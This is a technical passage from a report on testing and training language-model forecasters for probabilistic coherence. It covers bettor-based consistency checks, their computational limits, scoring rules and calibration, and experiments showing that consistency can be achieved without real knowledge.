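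The parity forecaster also passes much stricter tests. A checker could demand a distribution for every small group of events and require the distributions to agree wherever two groups overlap. The Lasserre hierarchy, also known as sum-of-squares, is a series of tests that require this and more, with higher levels covering larger groups. Schoenebeck showed that random parity systems pass these tests up to a level proportional to the number of events. According to Barak's *SOS Lecture 3*, Grigoriev first proved this in *Linear lower bound on degrees of Positivstellensatz calculus proofs for the parity* (2001), and Schoenebeck rediscovered it. *Explicit Lower Bounds Against Ω(n)-Rounds of Sum-of-Squares* (2022) constructs specific systems, rather than random ones, that pass the same tests, although a smaller share of their statements must be false.

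Ordinary algebra, by contrast, makes the contradiction easy to find. If an odd number of A, B and C will happen, and an odd number of A, D and E will happen, then an even number of B, C, D and E will happen. Repeating this step is Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, and a computer can do it quickly for 1,000 events. Each step involves only three statements, so it might seem that a checker with small tuples could do the same, as it could with "A or B or C".

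Schoenebeck's proof shows why that doesn't work with short questions. Any derivation of the contradiction must at some point depend on a medium-sized group of the original statements. In a random system, a group of that size contains many events that appear in only one of its statements. Those events cannot cancel out, so the statement derived from the group must include them all. For large systems, the checker would have to ask whether an odd number of events will happen from a long list covering a fixed share of all the events. No forecasting site would publish such a question, and a filter for sensible questions would reject it.

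Elimination is also fragile, as Barak points out, because it relies on exact contradictions and fails with a little noise. In some systems of three-event statements, there is an outcome that makes 99% of the statements true, while in others no outcome makes more than 51% true. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that telling these two kinds of system apart is NP-hard. Suppose a forecaster gives probability 1 to every statement, and a bettor sells the forecaster an equal stake on each. The bettor's guaranteed profit is at most 1% of the total stake in the first case and at least 49% in the second, but no efficient method can always tell which case applies unless P = NP.

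Some methods are faster than sum-of-squares on noisy systems, but still slow. The 2026 paper *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* gives a method for partly random systems that runs in time 2 to a power proportional to *n*/log *n*, whereas for sum-of-squares the power is proportional to *n*.

### What a limited bettor tests

The two constructions are examples of a general relation between how many questions a bettor can bet on and what kind of consistency those bets can test. Dragonevskiy states this relation as a "ladder" theorem. On rung *k*, a bettor can bet on at most *k* questions, and Inc_*k* is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

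The first part of the theorem is that Inc_*k* equals the worst violation of *k*-local consistency. A set of forecasts is *k*-locally consistent if, for every group of *k* questions, some distribution reproduces the answers in that group. The distribution may differ between groups, as it did for the three pairs of candidates, whereas full coherence requires a single distribution for all the questions.

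The proof applies the equality between profit and distance to each group separately. The result of a bet on *k* questions depends only on how those *k* turn out, so the other forecasts do not matter. The best bet overall is on the group whose forecasts are furthest from coherent ones. So if Inc_*k* is zero, no bet on *k* questions can guarantee a profit.

The second part is that the profit never falls from one rung to the next, and that at the top rung, which covers every question, it equals the full guaranteed profit. The exclusive events and the parity statements show how unevenly it can rise. With 100 exclusive events at 1/9, the profit is zero through rung nine and then increases gradually, to 1/90 at rung ten and 1/9 − 1/20, or 0.061, at rung 20. In the parity system, it is zero through rung 40 and at least 0.45 at the top. A profit of zero on one rung therefore puts no useful limit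 on the profit on higher rungs, unless we know something about the kind of questions involved.

Dragonevskiy's definition also requires the group of questions to match an inference rule from a given list, such as negation, conjunction or transitivity (if X is higher than Y and Y is higher than Z, then X is higher than Z). A checker with a short list may miss contradictions even in groups within its size limit. Under this definition, the theorem equates the profit with the violations in the groups that match a rule on the list.

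The last part of the theorem is that the whole test takes polynomial time for a fixed *k*, because the number of groups is at most a polynomial in the number of questions and each group needs only a small linear program. The test can still be slow, since a thousand questions contain about 8 trillion groups of five. Deciding full coherence is harder still, because that problem is NP-complete.

Dragonevskiy uses the ladder to predict that a model trained against bettors on rung *k* will become more consistent on new questions up to that rung, but not on the next one. The theorem doesn't imply this, since it describes what a test can detect and not what a model learns. Dragonevskiy's own training experiments had mixed results.

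### What the hardness result covers

The NP-completeness result comes from Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*. They studied lists of logical statements, each with a stated probability, and in effect asked whether the probabilities are coherent. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains the connection between their problem and coherence. Dragonevskiy also credits Pitowsky (1991), whose *Correlation polytopes* studies the geometry of the probabilities that events and their combinations can have.

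The problem is hard even when the questions are short. Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove this using network colouring, which is like timetabling exams. Suppose each exam must be on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and two exams that share a student cannot be on the same day. A forecaster gives each exam a 1/3 chance of each day. It also gives probability 1 to the statements that no exam is on two days and that no two exams with a student in common are on the same day. Every question concerns at most two events.

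If a valid timetable exists, these forecasts are coherent. Moving every exam to the next day, with Wednesday's exams going to Monday, gives a second valid timetable, and doing so again gives a third. Giving each of the three timetables probability 1/3 reproduces all the forecasts. If no valid timetable exists, no distribution can fit them. Checking whether the forecasts are coherent therefore means deciding whether a valid timetable exists, which is NP-complete for three days. The forecasts fail, for example, when four exams all clash with one another. The events "this exam is on Monday" are then four mutually exclusive events with probability 1/3 each, which add up to 4/3, even though every group of three passes.

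A coherent set of forecasts always has a short proof of its coherence. For 1,000 questions, some probability distribution over at most 1,001 of the possible outcomes reproduces the forecasts, and anyone given those outcomes and their weights can verify this quickly. The hard part is finding the right outcomes among as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

NP-completeness describes the worst cases, but ordinary forecasting questions often have a simple structure. A thousand questions about whether a share price will end the year above various thresholds have only 1,001 possible combinations of answers, because a price above $90 is also above $80. A single linear program can therefore check all the forecasts together. Similarly, a checker given the fact that 100 candidates are rivals for one office can add up their forecasts and check whether the total exceeds 100%. The size of the tuple hides this contradiction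 only if the checker never tests the whole list.

Georgakopoulos and colleagues found classes of questions that are easy to check. In one class, each question is about at most two events, and the links between events never form a loop. An example is a chain of any length in which each event is linked only to the next.

They also gave a general method that replaces the enormous list of outcomes with a series of searches. In betting terms, each round proposes a set of stakes and looks for the outcome that is worst for the bettor, and the result guides the next proposal. The number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of questions. Finding the worst outcome can be hard, but it is a standard optimisation problem for which specialised programs and rules of thumb exist. A checker could use such a method on the events that interest its users, without a guarantee that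 it would work on every possible set.

The logical relations between questions can also be known in advance. Dragonevskiy's training questions come from templates, so the possible outcomes of each small group are known when the program writes the questions, and calculating the profit takes little compute. Dragonevskiy expects the hardness to matter only in free text, where someone must first work out which claims bear on one another.

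The parity systems are also far from practice. People rarely ask whether an odd number of ten unrelated events will happen, and nothing suggests that language models would give confident forecasts on 140,000 such questions. The models tested so far give contradictory forecasts even for questions as simple as an event and its negation. These constructions limit what we can infer from a perfect score on small tuples, but they aren't evidence that a real forecaster's contradictions occur mainly in large ones.

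The hardness result is about checking arbitrary probabilities that someone else has supplied, so Dragonevskiy is wrong to conclude from it that any bounded agent, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some rung. A forecaster can choose its own probabilities. It could pick one possible outcome, such as a future in which every company, government and record stays as it is today, and answer 1 to each question that is true in that outcome and 0 to the rest. These answers would be coherent on every rung and take almost no computation to work out.

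## Whether passing many checks requires knowing anything

Nobody would deliberately build a forecaster that answers every question according to one imagined future. A supporter of consistency training can reply that a real model, trained on many kinds of check, would learn a better way to forecast.

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass PARAPHRASE, EXPEVIDENCE and NEGATION by always answering 50%, so a bad forecaster can easily overfit a single check. But they expect that consistency under a variety of checks "is difficult without a consistent world model". A world model is an internal picture of how things are and how they change, from which a forecaster derives all its answers.

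### The argument for optimism

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. There are too many relations among questions for a model to satisfy them one by one.
2. One underlying model of the world satisfies all of them at once.
3. Training on varied checks finds that model.
4. The model it finds is about the real world.

Research on neural networks offers some support. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that as networks grow and train on more tasks, their internal representations converge on a statistical model of the reality behind their data. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) tested a version of this idea in a miniature world made of the coordinates of 5,075 cities. The training data came from seven geometric tasks about the cities. Models that trained on several tasks developed similar internal maps, even when they had no tasks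 in common. Some tasks, however, made it harder for the models to fit new cities into the map in later training.

In both cases the training data come from the world the model is supposed to learn about. The right answer to a question about the distance between two cities depends on where the cities are. A consistency check on distances would need no such data. It might require that the distance from A to C is no more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. A map of an invented country passes that check, and so does a map with every city at the same point.

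### Three rules that know nothing about events

Three simple forecasting rules show where the argument fails. The first always answers 0.5. The second treats each base question as an independent fair coin toss and calculates the answers to compound questions from that, giving 1/4 to "P and Q", 3/4 to "P or Q", and 1/2 to "Q given P". The third answers from one fixed imagined scenario, giving 1 to whatever is true in it and 0 to whatever is false.

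The table applies these rules to the ten conditions. In the imagined scenario, P happens and Q does not, except in PARAPHRASE and CONSEQUENCE, where Q must be true if P is. The tallies are this report's own calculation and do not come from Paleka and colleagues' paper.

| Check | Always 0.5 | Independent fair coins | One imagined scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
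| PARAPHRASE | 0.5 = 0.5 | 1/2 = 1/2 | 1 = 1 |
| CONSEQUENCE | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 1/2 ≤ 1/2 | 1 ≤ 1 |
| AND | 0.5 is within 0 to 0.5 | 1/4 is within 0 to 1/2 | 0 is the only value allowed |
| OR | 0.5 is within 0.5 to 1 | 3/4 is within 1/2 to 1 | 1 is the only value allowed |
| ANDOR | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/4 + 1/4 | 1 + 0 = 1 + 0 |
| BUT | **fails:** 0.5 ≠ 0.5 + 0.5 | 3/4 = 1/2 + 1/4 | 1 = 1 + 0 |
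| COND | **fails:** 0.5 × 0.5 ≠ 0.5 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| CONDCOND | **fails:** 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≠ 0.5 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 | 1 × 0 × any answer = 0 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 | 1/2 = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 | 1 = any answer × 0 + 1 × 1 |
| Checks passed | 7 | 10 | 10 |

A forecaster that always answers 0.5 ignores the question but still satisfies millions of tuples of seven different kinds, so the number of relations alone is no obstacle. It clearly fails the other three kinds. On BUT, for example, its logarithmic violation score is ln(32/27), or about 0.17, which is 17 times the threshold for failing. But the number of checks passed is a poor measure of how much a forecaster knows, since one that always answers 0 passes nine of the ten and fails only NEGATION.

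The coin rule takes more skill, because a forecaster that follows it has to recognise words such as "and", "or" and "given", and do some arithmetic. But the rule uses no information about any event, and its forecasts aren't consistent. It gives each of three candidates, A, B and C, a 1/2 chance of winning an office that only one can hold, and it gives a 1/4 chance that A and B both win. A bettor who sells the forecaster a ticket on that impossible event at that price keeps all the money. The rule is therefore a counterexample to the premise that training finds one consistent model, because a model that reached the rule would already have a perfect score on all ten checks, and the reward would not favour any change.

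Wider coverage would catch the coin rule. The checker could either use facts that connect base questions, such as that only one candidate can win, or apply PARAPHRASE to compound questions. "The share price will end the year above $90 or above $80" means the same as "The share price will end the year above $80", but the rule gives the first 3/4 and the second 1/2.

A forecaster could respond by spreading its probability evenly over the outcomes that these facts allow, giving each of the three candidates 1/3. It would then have learned which events exclude each other, but it would still give the favourite the same chance as a candidate who is very unlikely to win.

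No amount of coverage would catch a forecaster that answers every question from the imagined scenario, because answers that all come from a single distribution are coherent. If the condition in a conditional question is false in the scenario, the ten checks multiply the answer by zero, so any answer passes. A stricter checker could also require F(Q given P) and F(not Q given P) to add up to 1 in that case. The forecaster can meet that requirement by using a fixed list of scenarios and answering each conditional question from the first one in which the condition is true.

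This rule doesn't challenge the first three premises, but it is a counterexample to the last, that the model will be about the real world. None of the three rules refutes the second premise, since a single coherent model does satisfy every relation at once. But countless such models exist, and the true one does no better on the checks than the others. Andrews likewise notes that if a forecaster passes every coherence test, some prior belief fits its answers, but that belief "could be terrible".

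Some existing models come close to answering from a single scenario. Dragonevskiy measured how far models' answers were from 50%, on a scale from 0 (every answer is 50%) to 1 (every answer is 0% or 100%). Qwen2.5-7B, whose median guaranteed profit was almost zero, was close to 1 on nearly every kind of question. Its low violation score may come largely from being certain about everything. SmolLM3-3B was much more certain about real subjects than about fictional ones, as an informed model should be, but the violation score cannot distinguish this pattern from certainty about everything.

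### Knowledge that a model already has

A language model has learned a great deal from text before consistency training begins, so the training might only need to draw this knowledge out.

There is good evidence that something like this can work. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that labels examples without human help. It searches for labels that are logically consistent and mutually predictable, meaning the pretrained model could guess each label from the others. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet trained this way scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code.

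Logical consistency plays a small part in this method, blocking trivial solutions such as giving every example the same label. The knowledge comes from the other requirement, that the labels predict each other, because this is measured with the pretrained model.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theory of why such methods succeed. They use "coherence" to mean the joint probability that a model assigns to a whole set of answers, not obedience to the laws of probability. They study methods that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones by preferring sets of answers that are probable under some prior. The prior closest to the process that generated the data gives the best worst-case guarantee on accuracy. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available, and they describe the supervision as "already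 embedded in the pretrained prior".

A checker that tests only the laws of probability has no prior about which scenarios are likely. A scenario in which Iceland wins the next five World Cups passes the ten checks as easily as any other, though a pretrained model would give it a very low probability. Starting from a pretrained model may still help if training changes it so little that most of its knowledge survives, but a good consistency score is not evidence that the knowledge survived.

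Methods that draw on a model's knowledge may also find a feature other than truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, studied contrast-consistent search. This method searches inside a model for a feature that gives confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation, in the hope that this feature is truth. They proved that arbitrary features can have the same structure. For example, the answer to whether a certain character would agree with a statement also changes from yes to no when the statement is negated. In their experiments, such methods found whichever feature was most prominent.

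In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods, including one based on mutual predictability. In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the prompt included a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. In another, they had to sort politicians' statements by factual correctness, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. No method was reliable, and combining methods or adding labelled examples from easier tasks helped only partly.

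These experiments concern true-or-false labels, not forecasts, but the same problem applies to forecasting. A model could give fully consistent forecasts that reflect what commentators expect, or what one party's supporters hope for, and they would pass every consistency check that the real chances would pass.

### Moving to the nearest coherent forecast

The best defense of consistency is a theorem by Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007). *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* proves that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. A forecaster can therefore improve its score by removing a contradiction, even if it learns nothing about the world. The theorem covers the Brier score and every other continuous scoring rule that gives forecasters the best expected score for stating their real beliefs.

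For the Brier score, the proof is geometric. With two questions, P and not-P, the possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts are the points on the line between them. With more questions, the coherent forecasts form a solid shape whose corners are the possible outcomes. An incoherent forecast lies outside the shape, and moving it to the nearest point of the shape brings it closer to every corner. The Brier score is based on the squared distance to the corner for the actual outcome, and the move reduces that squared distance by at least the square of the distance moved.

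Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.6 to both P and not-P. If P happens, the summed squared error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52, and the sum is the same if P does not happen. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.5 and 0.5, which score 0.50 in both cases, a certain improvement but only of 0.02.

An informed forecaster might give 0.9 to P and 0.1 to not-P. These forecasts score 0.02 if P happens and 1.62 if it does not. If the chance of P is 90%, they average 0.18. Knowing the real chance improves the average score by 0.32 over giving 0.5 to each, which is sixteen times the gain from removing the contradiction.

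A forecaster gains more by correcting a larger contradiction. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to a broader event that includes it. Moving both forecasts to 0.75 lowers the summed error by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only the broader one happens.

For the models in use today, the guaranteed improvement in average squared error can be tiny. The guaranteed profit is the largest change any forecast needs to reach the nearest coherent set, and the guaranteed improvement is at most the square of that profit. The average profit against GPT-OSS-120B on stock returns is 0.002, and a profit of that size limits the improvement to 0.000004. Even for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model in that comparison at 0.199, the limit is about 0.04.

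The second half of the theorem is that no coherent set of forecasts scores better than another in every outcome. Uninformed forecasts of 0.5 for P and 0.5 for not-P score better than informed forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 whenever P doesn't happen. So no change is certain to improve a coherent forecaster's score, and the theorem can't be used to rank informed forecasts above uninformed ones that are also coherent.

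Dragonevskiy extends the result to incomplete checkers. Moving forecasts to the nearest ones that satisfy only some of the conditions, such as NEGATION alone, still lowers the squared error in every outcome, but it doesn't necessarily put more forecasts on the right side of 50%. When Dragonevskiy applied such a correction to a small model without any training, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points on pairs of a statement and its negation but fell by 3.3 points on pairs that put the same statement in two formats.

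### Why training can end up somewhere else

The theorem describes one particular change to the forecasts, and training on a violation score may produce a different one. The score is zero for every coherent set of forecasts, however far it is from the original set. A model that starts with 0.6 for both P and not-P could move to any pair *x* and 1 − *x* and get a perfect score. Only pairs with *x* between about 0.490 and 0.510 have a lower summed error than the original forecasts whether or not P happens. Moving to 1 and 0 also removes the contradiction, but it raises the summed error from 0.52 to 2 if P does not happen.

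The way models produce probabilities can also change which coherent forecasts training reaches. A language model calculates the probability of an answer from internal scores that work like log odds, and a forecast near 0 or 1 changes little when its log odds change. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to P and 0.5 to not-P, and training adjusts the log odds of each forecast separately, in small steps along the gradient of the violation. The 0.5 forecast moves much faster than the 0.99 forecast. The pair ends at about 0.98 and 0.02, whereas the nearest coherent pair is 0.745 and 0.255.

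| Forecasts for P and not-P | Summed squared error if P happens | If P does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.5 (start) | 0.25 | 1.23 |
| 0.745 and 0.255 (nearest coherent pair) | 0.13 | 1.11 |
| 0.98 and 0.02 (end of training) | 0.001 | 1.92 |

In this example, training keeps the more confident forecast and adjusts the other to be consistent with it. This is good if the confidence came from knowledge and bad otherwise, but the violation score is the same in both cases.

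In a real model, all the forecasts depend on the same weights, so adjusting one affects thousands of others. A small change to the weights might push every answer towards 50%, or make every answer more extreme, and either could remove more contradictions than careful corrections to individual forecasts. Both kinds of collapse occurred in Dragonevskiy's first training experiment, which rewarded correct answers to factual questions but did not apply a Brier score to the statements tested for consistency.

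A developer could avoid part of the problem by calculating the nearest coherent forecasts and training the model to reproduce them, much like the correction loop that Paleka and colleagues suggest. The targets would be certain to beat the original forecasts on the questions in the tuple. But the training also changes the model's answers to other questions, which the theorem would not cover.

### What scoring against outcomes adds

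Dragonevskiy observes that "a coherent flat-earther is unexploitable by logical books", and that knowledge enters only through the outcome anchor, the part of the training reward that scores forecasts against known answers.

The choice of scoring rule matters because only a proper rule gives the true probability the best expected score. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24, while 0.65 has 0.2425 and 0.5 has 0.25. Absolute error is not proper. For the same event, it averages 0.48 for a forecast of 0.6, 0.47 for 0.65 and 0.40 for 1. An anchor based on absolute error would push forecasts to 0 or 1, which are the forecasts a forecaster already gives if it answers from one imagined scenario.

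The Brier score shows that all three rules are uninformed. Always answering 0.5 and tossing fair coins both score 0.25 on base questions. The imagined scenario scores 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, so if it is wrong on 30% of questions, its Brier score is 0.30, which is worse than always answering 0.5.

The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses to separate reliability from expertise. The calibration score measures whether events happen as often as the forecasts imply, for example whether it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The refinement score measures how much the outcomes still vary among days with the same forecast. Lower is better for both.

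Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the refinement score is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A third says 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry ones. The third forecaster is badly calibrated, since rain always follows its 75% forecasts, but its Brier score is only 0.0625 because it separates the rainy days from the dry ones.

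Calibration is easier to repair than expertise. Foster and Hart prove that it can be repaired day by day, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this removes the calibration error from the Brier score and keeps the expertise. If it always rains after a forecast of 75% and never after one of 25%, the procedure changes those forecasts to 100% and 0%. It cannot add expertise to the forecasts of someone who says 50% every day.

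In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) show that the same split works for every proper scoring rule. Good calibration under the Brier score implies good calibration under every bounded proper rule. But the ranking of forecasters by expertise can depend on the rule, because one perfectly calibrated forecaster can beat another under the Brier score and lose to it under a different rule.

### Calibration without knowledge

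An uninformed forecaster could pass consistency checks even if we also tested it for calibration. Suppose 35% of the questions on a forecasting site resolve to yes. A forecaster could assign a 35% chance to every base question, treat the questions as independent, and calculate the probabilities for compound questions from that. It would satisfy all ten of Paleka and colleagues' conditions and be perfectly calibrated on the base questions. Its Brier score on them would be 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

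Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of events without knowing anything about it in advance, not even how often questions resolve to yes. They describe forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the events. If the forecaster follows a fixed procedure, the opponent can choose rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and dry weather otherwise, so the forecasts end up far from the actual frequencies. Choosing at random among several forecasts prevents this, and the right randomisation brings the forecasts as close as desired to the actual frequencies.

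More elaborate tests have the same weakness. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proves this for any pass-or-fail test based on the forecasts and the outcomes, as long as the test does not reject a forecaster who states the true probabilities. For each such test, someone who does not know the true probabilities can still produce forecasts that pass on every sequence of outcomes. Shmaya later proved a similar result for infinite sequences, covering practically every test anyone could write down.

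These results don't apply to the Brier score, because it has no natural pass mark. A test that failed every forecaster with a score above 0.2 would reject someone who correctly gave 50% to each toss of a fair coin. The score is useful for comparing forecasters on the same questions, where the better informed one can expect to do better. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from uninformative procedures. An anchor should therefore reward the whole Brier score, or another proper score, rather than calibration alone.

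Calibration does not ensure consistency either. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on factual questions that take two steps to answer. They sampled 16 answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. Anyone who can answer the whole question can also answer the second step when given the result of the first, so confidence in the second step should be at least as high. On 31% of the questions, the model was less confident about the second step than about the whole question.

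This measure of confidence was also the best calibrated of the three tested, with a typical gap of 0.25 between confidence and accuracy on a separate set of factual questions. The gap was at least 0.70 for the other two, one of which was the confidence the model stated when asked. Despite its worse calibration, stated confidence looked more consistent. It violated the rule on only 4.9% of questions, because nearly all the stated figures were close to 100%, and 1 × 1 = 1.

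Changes to a model did not always affect calibration and consistency in the same way. Matta and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version that had further training on human feedback. That training improved calibration slightly, but it made the model's confidence in two-step questions fit its confidence in the separate steps 15% less well. Asking a smaller Llama model to reason step by step improved both. These comparisons used only 200 questions per task, and the method assumes that variation among sampled answers reflects the model's uncertainty, but the results are enough to show that developers cannot infer one property from the other.

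An anchor can score only questions with known answers, but consistency can extend what a model learns from them to other questions. Suppose scoring against outcomes has taught a model to judge whether companies will survive the next few years, and it gives a struggling airline a 10% chance of lasting until 2030. To be consistent, it must give the airline at most a 10% chance of lasting until 2035, although nobody can score that forecast yet. Consistency narrows the forecast much less for a healthy airline, because a 90% chance of lasting until 2030 allows any forecast from 0% to 90% for 2035.

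## What happened when forecasters were trained or corrected on a few relations

Researchers have tried to make language models more consistent by correcting their answers and by training them. Each experiment with probabilities used only a few relations, so tests on other relations can show whether consistency improved on those too.

### Correcting an answer with related questions

ArbitrageForecaster, a program by Paleka and colleagues, corrects a model's answers without changing the model. They ran it on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each question, the program writes the related questions that a relation requires and asks the model for a forecast on each. It then treats the forecasts as market prices and finds the consistent set that a trader would move them to for the largest guaranteed profit. It returns only the corrected forecast for the original question.

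With NEGATION, this amounts to averaging the model's forecast for P with 1 minus its forecast for not-P. The program averages them in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the model gives 0.9 to P and 0.5 to not-P, the program averages 0.9 with 1 − 0.5 and returns 0.75.

The correction doesn't guarantee consistency even on the relation it uses. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. For the original question, the program averages 0.5 and 0.6 and answers about 0.55. For the first paraphrase, it averages 0.6 and 0.7 and answers about 0.65, so the two answers are still 0.1 apart.

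Paleka and colleagues therefore also applied the program to its own output, up to a depth of four. At depth two, the answer to the original question combines all three forecasts and comes to about 0.60. They proved that the violations shrink to zero if repeated correction settles on values strictly between 0 and 1, but nothing guarantees that it will settle. Negation is an easier case than paraphrase because the negation of a negation is nearly the original question, so the program uses almost the same pair whichever question it starts from.

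Repeated correction is also expensive. Using all ten relations takes 49 model calls per question at depth one and 49⁴, or about 5.8 million, at depth four, which would cost roughly $2,500 per question even with GPT-4o mini. The experiments therefore used only NEGATION, PARAPHRASE, the two together, and EXPEVIDENCE.

The table gives the average violation scores on news questions. The columns for NEGATION, PARAPHRASE and the two together show results at depth four. For EXPEVIDENCE, the program made four corrections in a row, each with a new related question.

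| Check | No correction | NEGATION | PARAPHRASE | Both | EXPEVIDENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| CONSEQUENCE | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| AND | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| OR | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| ANDOR | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
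| BUT | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| COND | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| CONDCOND | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| All ten together | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced failures on its own relation. Correcting with NEGATION cut the failure rate on negation pairs from 43% to 9%, and correcting with PARAPHRASE cut the failure rate on paraphrase pairs from 27% to 3%. Using both cut the rates to 6% for negation and 2% for paraphrase, so the second correction did not undo the first.

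But the NEGATION correction made the model less consistent overall. The scores for BUT and COND roughly doubled, and the share of AND tuples that failed rose from 20% to 65%. The correction may have raised the forecasts for compound questions, which would fit these numbers. Suppose the model gives 25% to P, 75% to not-P, 10% to "P and Q", and 30% to the wordy negation of "P and Q". The program leaves P at 25%. For "P and Q" it averages 10% and 70% in log odds and gets 34%, which is higher than the forecast for P. Higher forecasts for compound questions would also explain why OR improved, because "P or Q" has to be at least as likely as P and as Q.

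The worse Brier score is compatible with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which says that some coherent set of forecasts always beats an incoherent one. The theorem applies to the whole set, but the program returns only one forecast from it. For example, the program corrects forecasts of 0.9 for P and 0.5 for not-P to 0.75 and 0.25. If P happens, the correction has worsened the forecast for P and improved only the forecast for not-P, which the program discards.

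The other two corrections improved the Brier score by about 0.01. Almost all of that gain came from the first round, as expected if the corrections were averaging out noise in the model's answers. EXPEVIDENCE also lowered the average violation on all ten checks, the most encouraging result in the table, but the share of negation pairs that failed rose from 43% to 53%. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the corrections did not reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on relations the corrections did not use. They suggest comparing the EXPEVIDENCE correction with a model that simply considers the same related questions before it answers.

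These experiments show that enforcing one relation can make forecasts less consistent on others. The model's weights never changed, so the experiments cannot show what a model would learn from consistency training.

### Training against a fixed bettor

Dragonevskiy's experiments did change the weights. The main ones used Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the Qwen models discussed earlier, and tested it on facts instead of future events. A program wrote the statements from templates, for example about which of two mountains is higher.

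A control model was trained for 1,000 steps to answer factual questions correctly. A second model was trained on the same questions with an added penalty, equal to the most a bettor could be sure to win by betting against its answers to two questions. For a statement and its negation, the penalty is half of |F(P) + F(not P) − 1|. For the same statement in two formats, it is half the difference between the answers. A formula gives the best bet, so this bettor needs no training, unlike the bettor in a later experiment, which had to learn to find contradictions.

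In this experiment, the median negation profit fell to 0.003 with the penalty, as described earlier. In the control, it rose to 0.331, so training on facts alone made the model less consistent. But the model trained with the penalty was less accurate than the control. It scored 79% on new facts, against 86% for the control, and 70% on questions that required a chain of comparisons, against 95%.

These averages hide large differences between the four runs, which differed only in their random seed. One run ended with a negation profit of 0.006, 86% accuracy on facts and 98% on chains, so it became consistent without losing knowledge. Two others did no better than chance on the chains. Dragonevskiy found both collapses described earlier, one towards 50% and the other towards extreme answers that agree with each other whether or not they are true. The penalty did not push the model out of either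 state, and the reward for correct facts was evidently too weak to prevent the collapse.

### Adding known answers

In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy added an outcome anchor, a Brier score on the statements whose truth was known. A true statement should get a probability of 1 and its negation 0. Statements about fictional things had no anchor, since 50% is an honest answer for them.

Across ten runs, the median negation profit was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 in the control. Accuracy on facts was 85%, compared with 83% in the control, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Eight of the ten runs passed the test for stability. Of the other two, one had lost real knowledge, and the other scored 84% on chains of comparisons, where 85% was required.

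Besides adding the anchor, Dragonevskiy cut the penalty's weight from 1 to 0.3, scored the model on a separate set of questions every 200 steps, and kept the version with the best combination of accuracy and consistency. The lower weight probably doesn't explain the stability, because four runs with the anchor and the original weight averaged 95% on chains. Keeping the best version might explain some of it, since this can discard a model that collapses late in training. No run used the penalty and this selection without the anchor, so we can't separate the anchor's effect from that of the selection.

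A later comparison removed the penalty and kept the anchor.

| Training | Median profit from negations | Mean profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only (control) | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 |
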